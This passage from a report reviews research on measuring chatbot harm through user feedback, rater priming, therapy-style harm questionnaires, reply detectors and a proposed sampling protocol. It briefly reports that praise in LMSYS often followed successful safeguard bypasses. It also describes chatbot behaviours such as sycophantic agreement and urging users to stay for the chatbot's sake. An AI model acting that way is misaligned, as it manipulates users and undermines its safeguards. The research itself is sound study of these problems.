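Liu and colleagues found another problem with praise in two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. The LMSYS conversations came from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of these independently. They agreed well on whether a message contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70) and somewhat less well on the exact kind of praise or complaint (0.60).

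They then used a program to find more feedback in both collections. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS, they were also the most poorly written on average, and many were attempts to get round the chatbot's safeguards. In WildChat, praise tended to follow clear, demanding requests. Training on praise could therefore reward good work in WildChat but broken safeguards in LMSYS. The researchers noticed the praise for broken safeguards by reading examples, and they don't report how common it was.

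Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback improved two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. The table shows the results for WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
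| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised replies as good examples, criticised ones as bad | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| A stronger model's new answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| A stronger model's new answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| A stronger model's answers revised to address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

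Training on the content of users' complaints gave the best results on the short questions. On WildBench, the harder test, it left Vicuna worse than before the training, and it helped Mistral much less than training on new answers to random requests did. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

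### Failures that only the user points out

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the way researchers evaluate improved replies hides the value of feedback. They introduced errors into good replies, for example by removing the part of a database command that limited which accounts it would delete. They then had two models try to improve the replies, with and without a simulated complaint, and repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

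| Replies and model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Introduced errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at real conversations in which only the reply written using the complaint had fixed the problem. An AI judge preferred that reply in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, though it could also declare a tie. Liu and colleagues also used AI judges, so their results may understate what the models learned from complaints.

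The figures for real conversations are less certain. A reply counted as fixed if another model classified it as addressing the complaint, which is easier to achieve for a model that has seen the complaint. Human checks agreed only weakly with those classifications (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the introduced errors). But the experiment with introduced errors is good evidence that a complaint can reveal a fault that a model would otherwise miss.

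Companies can filter complaints before training on them, but this can discard important information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, they would leave out a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. That makes sense for recipes, but the same filter might treat an eating disorder as a personal preference and discard a complaint about a dangerous diet plan. A company could send such complaints to a safety team even if it doesn't train on them.

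Companies can also use ratings to monitor a chatbot without training it on them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's predictions and the actual change in hearts. Meta could therefore hold back a version that users would probably like less. They recommend doing this only alongside checks for safety, accuracy and helpfulness, because hearts mostly reflect a positive tone. A fall in ratings is a good reason to investigate a new version, but a rise is poor evidence that it is safe, since users also liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

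## How can people be asked about harm more reliably?

A heart or a thumbs-up combines several judgements in one click, and users usually give it before they know how things turned out. Psychotherapy researchers face a similar difficulty with clients who leave a session feeling fine, and since the 1980s they have developed forms that ask about help and harm separately. AI researchers have tried asking raters to think about their own experience before rating, and have also tried scoring the chatbot's behaviour without asking the user.

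### Prompting raters to draw on their own experience

An outside reader sorting texts quickly may never think of experiences of their own that would help them see a harm. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether a short conversation beforehand makes a difference. They recruited 104 people in Canada and the United States to judge synthetic social media posts about immigration, religion or gender. They chose posts that would sound like ordinary opinion to some readers and hostile to others, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

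Sixty people first read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them a few questions about their connection to the subject and turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating posts. The other 44 people skipped these steps. Everyone rated ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and explained each rating.

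| | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Rated "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Spread of ratings (entropy) | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |

Entropy would be 0 if everyone gave a post the same rating and about 2.32 if all five ratings were equally common.

People may have remembered something relevant and noticed a harm they would otherwise have missed. They may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues accept that either could explain the higher harm ratings, but they think the wider spread of ratings counts against the second explanation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because ratings also spread out when some people take a hint and others ignore it. Ratings made without the conversation leaned towards the harmless end of the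 scale, so moving some of them up would have increased entropy even if nobody had remembered anything.

The posts about gender are better evidence that the conversation did more than push people towards "harmful". Their harm ratings hardly changed on average (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), but their spread increased more than for any other subject. Some participants also gave their own experience as a reason for a lower rating. But only 24 people rated these posts, and people with direct experience of a subject didn't rate posts as more harmful overall than others did.

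The researchers also read 240 explanations from 24 participants. About half of the explanations written after the conversation drew on the person's own experience, group membership or familiarity with similar arguments, compared with a fifth of the others. However, 44% of those written after the conversation had no detectable connection with the person's first-person account, and two of the twelve people who had the conversation ended every explanation with the same sentence. Five of the twelve accounts also contained something the person's answers didn't support, so some of the "experience" may have come from the chatbot.

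A fairer comparison would also give the second group a conversation, but about something unrelated. The posts had no real targets, so the ratings couldn't be checked against how a target felt. With chatbot replies, researchers could prompt half of a group of outside readers and see which half's ratings came closer to the user's own. Without such a test, a company could use prompting to get whichever harm rate it wanted, a risk that Munir and colleagues raise.

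### Asking separately about help and harm

The Helpful Aspects of Therapy form deals with a different fault, the single score that hides a harmful moment in a mostly useful session. In *Helpful and Hindering Events in Psychotherapy*, Castonguay, Boswell and colleagues (2010) had clients of 13 American therapists answer two questions from it after every session:

- "Did anything particularly helpful happen during this session?"
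- "Did anything happen during this session which might have been hindering?"

Clients who answered yes described the event and rated it from 1 (slightly helpful or hindering) to 4 (extremely). Some versions of the form include more questions. In *Therapeutic Mask*, a study of adolescents, participants also explained what had made an event helpful and what they had gained from it.

Three coders sorted 1,474 events, 428 described by clients and the rest by therapists, into categories. After seven months of training, their reliability ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 for the types of event the researchers analysed. Trained readers can therefore sort such descriptions consistently, but this doesn't show that clients would describe the same events if asked again.

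One category covers things the therapist failed to do, and another covers approaches that didn't suit the client. Both are useful for chatbots too. A user could report Reply B, the stock disclaimer, under the first, and an exercise plan that ignores a chronic illness under the second.

Clients reported few hindering events. Similarly, one man in *Studying the Efficacy of Psychodrama With the Hermeneutic Single Case Efficacy Design* filled in 87 forms and described 156 helpful events but only four hindering ones. Perhaps the therapy was good, but *Session Reactions Scale-3* (Řiháček, Elliott and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that clients tend to defer to their therapists and don't always disclose their reactions. Clients in the American study also knew that their therapist would read the card before the next session. Someone attached to a chatbot might hold back in the same way if the chatbot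 asked the questions.

Řiháček and colleagues tried to make criticism easier by softening the wording of their questionnaire. They replaced an item about feeling pressured, controlled or manipulated with one about feeling uncomfortable with the therapist's suggestions. The questionnaire has separate items for helpful and hindering reactions, so researchers can test whether harm is just the absence of help.

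Among the 242 clients who completed the long version, the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). Among 265 other clients who completed a 15-item version, the correlation was −0.52. The researchers had to discard most of the responses they received, so careless answers may have distorted the first figure. Even at −0.52, the helpfulness score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the harm score, so asking about only one is a poor substitute for asking about both.

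The British Psychological Society's *These are the therapist behaviours that are helpful or harmful* reports that researchers had 16 therapy clients watch a recording of their latest session and turn a dial to show how helpful or hindering each moment had been. A chatbot user could rate each reply in a transcript the same way, though this would mean reliving the conversation.

### Listing possible negative effects

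People don't always connect a bad night or an old memory with a conversation they had that afternoon. A list can remind them. The best-documented example is the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016) describe in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*. It has 32 statements, including "I experienced more anxiety", "Unpleasant memories resurfaced" and "I think that I have developed a dependency on my treatment". For each one, people answer up to three questions:

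1. Did you experience this?
2. If so, how badly did it affect you, from "not at all" to "extremely"?
3. Was the probable cause the treatment or other circumstances?

An open question at the end lets people mention anything the list missed. The third question is useful because anxiety can rise during treatment for many reasons.

The researchers tested the questionnaire on 653 people who had received psychological treatment. People answered related statements consistently, with an internal consistency of 0.95 out of 1 for the whole questionnaire. This doesn't show whether they would give the same answers a week later, and Herzog, Lauff and colleagues (2019) found no figures on this for the questionnaire in their review of such instruments, *Assessing the unwanted*. They identified nine instruments and could compare eight, but no kind of negative effect appeared in all eight.

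Researchers have since used a 20-item version to study AI therapy assistants. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) gave 68 Swedish adults with social anxiety four weeks of access to one of two assistants, both running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants could flag any reply as inappropriate, which would have sent it to a psychologist, but nobody did. Yet of the 45 people who completed the questionnaire, 31 (69%) reported at least one negative effect that they blamed on the treatment. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which 21 people reported.

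The flag and the questionnaire measured different things. Painful memories can be an expected part of therapy, and the reply that brought them up may have been appropriate. Participants were also fairly satisfied, with average scores of about 25 to 26 out of 32. But a company that counted only flags would have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. The researchers couldn't trace the effects to particular replies because they had encrypted the conversations on participants' devices.

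They also asked four open questions every week, including what had been most useful and what had been most frustrating. People complained that the assistant forgot what they had told it and repeated exercises. One person found it overwhelming that the app "just keeps responding no matter what". That problem lies in the whole exchange and would not be visible in any single reply.

A comparison group makes such results easier to interpret. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, people who got feedback from an AI reported an average of 4.4 negative effects, and those who got it from a human therapist reported 3.7. The difference was not statistically significant. Eleven participants (9.8%) ticked an item about suicidal thoughts, although the researchers had screened out people at high risk.

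The timing of the questions also matters. *Treatment Without Cost?* asked about negative effects only at the end of a 12-week online programme, and warns that looking back may have distorted the answers. The plan for *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression* has patients complete the questionnaire at every assessment, so that the researchers can tell lasting effects from passing ones.

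### Scoring the chatbot without asking the user

Companies can't give every user a questionnaire. Akpinar and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, score the chatbot's replies instead, because a company can see and change what its chatbot writes but can't see what happens in users' lives. This also reduces the need for staff to read users' private messages. Their eight risk factors are:

- claiming to be conscious
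- claiming to have emotions
- claiming to have a body
- claiming to have lived a human life
- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human company or a substitute for it
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user spy on someone or expose their private information.

The researchers tested several detectors. In the best one, a lightweight program checks each reply for each behaviour and passes only likely cases to a large language model. The system flags a behaviour if both detect it. On average across the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the instances in replies that a person had labelled. Claims to have emotions were the hardest to detect. The labelled replies mostly came from conversations designed to provoke the behaviours, so the share of correct flags could be lower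 in everyday use, where the behaviours are rarer.

The team then tried the system on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Using the language model to check every reply for every behaviour would have taken about 80,500 checks. The cheap program cut this by 97.1%, to roughly 2,300. That makes continuous monitoring much more affordable, but nobody had labelled the WildChat replies, so it's unknown how many risky ones the system missed. The team also reports that the combined system flagged 1.5% of the replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. This is odd, because a system that flags only replies the model also flags shouldn't flag more than the model does.

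The scores can show patterns over time. In 705 conversations from people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm, once a behaviour appeared, it was about four to seven times as likely as usual to appear in the next reply. Akpinar and colleagues haven't tested whether this repetition predicts harm to users.

A company can't tell how users took a reply without asking them. In posts by Replika users, the language model classified 27% of the chatbot's replies as claiming to have a body. About three-quarters of those replies contained role-play stage directions, and only the users can say whether they were playing along.

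The detector can also find only the harms on its list. None of the eight behaviours covers bad medical advice, so Replies A, B and C would probably all pass. A company could not tell from these scores that a diet plan had reached someone with an eating disorder, or that users were grieving for a companion it had withdrawn.

### A protocol for the medication example

Suppose a company wants to know how often medication advice harms its users, including the one who received Reply C and cancelled the appointment. It could combine these methods in five steps.

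1. **Draw a random sample of replies, whether or not users have rated them.** The company samples health replies more heavily and corrects for this afterwards. It also accepts reports from anyone who volunteers one, but counts them separately.
2. **Ask about helpfulness and harm separately, soon after the conversation.** The questions come from a separate form that the chatbot can't see.
3. **Ask for a reason in the user's own words.** This comes before any list of possible harms, so that the list doesn't suggest the answer. Follow-up questions like those in FeedbackGPT could help people who find it hard to explain.
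4. **Have a doctor read the exchange within a day or two.** The doctor knows what the user has said about the drug and the illness but not how the user rated the reply. A second doctor reads some of the same cases to check agreement.
5. **Ask again four weeks later.** Everyone in the sample gets the follow-up, including people who were satisfied. The company keeps both sets of answers.

The record for Reply C might look like this:

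| Who and when | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| User, same evening | How helpful was the reply, from 0 to 4? | 4 |
| | Did it make anything worse for you or anyone else? If so, how badly, from 1 to 4? | No |
| | What in the reply, or in your situation, explains your answers? | "I was dreading the appointment, and it trusted my judgement." |
| Doctor, next day | Could this advice harm this person? | Yes, because the illness could return before the user notices |
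| User, four weeks later | What did you do, and what happened? | Cancelled, then rebooked after a warning, and a test showed an early relapse |
| | How helpful was the reply, and did it make anything worse? | Helpfulness 1; yes, harm 2 |
| | What was the probable cause? | Partly the reply, partly my own decision |

The random sample makes it possible to estimate a rate. Suppose the company gets answers about 1,000 health replies and 1,000 others, and users report harm from 30 of the first group and 2 of the second. If 5% of all replies concern health, the overall rate is:

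0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.34%

Pooling the two groups without this correction would give 1.6%. The company can also check how many of those 32 people had used the report button. If two had, the company would have a first, very rough estimate of how readily users report harm.

Volunteered reports are still necessary for rare harms, because a random sample of 1,000 replies has about a 37% chance of containing no example of a harm that occurs, on average, once in every 1,000 replies.

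If many people don't answer, the estimate could be unreliable. In the American therapy study, only 38 of 121 clients completed a questionnaire about their progress at the end of treatment, and Castonguay and colleagues decided to pay people to complete it in their next study. The company should also pay people to answer, and publish how many it asked and how many replied.

No study has tested the whole protocol. Researchers studying therapy have used separate questions about help and harm, written descriptions and questions about probable causes, but mostly for whole sessions or courses of treatment. That these methods also suit single chatbot replies can only be inferred. The protocol includes the doctor's reading and the four-week follow-up because there is evidence that users and outsiders know different things and that some users change their minds. The choice of four weeks is a guess,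 and some illnesses return much later.

The company could test parts of the protocol while using it. It could repeat the first questions after two days for some users to see how stable their answers are. Asking early whether Reply C made anything worse might prompt the user to reconsider cancelling, so some users should get only the follow-up. If these users report more harm than those who were also asked early, the early questions may have changed what people did.

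### Caring for people who are distressed

Researchers often protect vulnerable people by leaving them out. Therapists in the American study didn't invite 11 clients whose condition made taking part unwise, for example because of suicide risk. Hlynsson and colleagues also excluded people at high risk of suicide, and a psychologist contacted those people to explain where they could get help. These precautions were sensible for a trial, but a company that excluded everyone in distress would learn little about the replies that can do the most damage.

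Before people answer, the company should tell them who will read their answers. It should also let them skip any question or have their answers deleted. Nobody should have to reread an upsetting conversation. Munir and colleagues limited their chatbot's interview to five turns and didn't press people who gave brief answers on sensitive subjects, which would be good rules here too.

If the form asks about suicidal thoughts, or someone mentions them in a comment, a trained person needs to read the answer the same day and be able to respond. An automatic message with a crisis number isn't enough for someone who has just explained that a chatbot's referral made them feel rejected.

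A doctor who judges Reply C dangerous also can't wait four weeks to see whether the illness returns. Someone has to tell the user to rebook the appointment, even though the warning may prevent the outcome the follow-up was supposed to measure. The company should record the warning along with the doctor's verdict, and if the user stays well, it shouldn't treat this as evidence that Reply C was safe.
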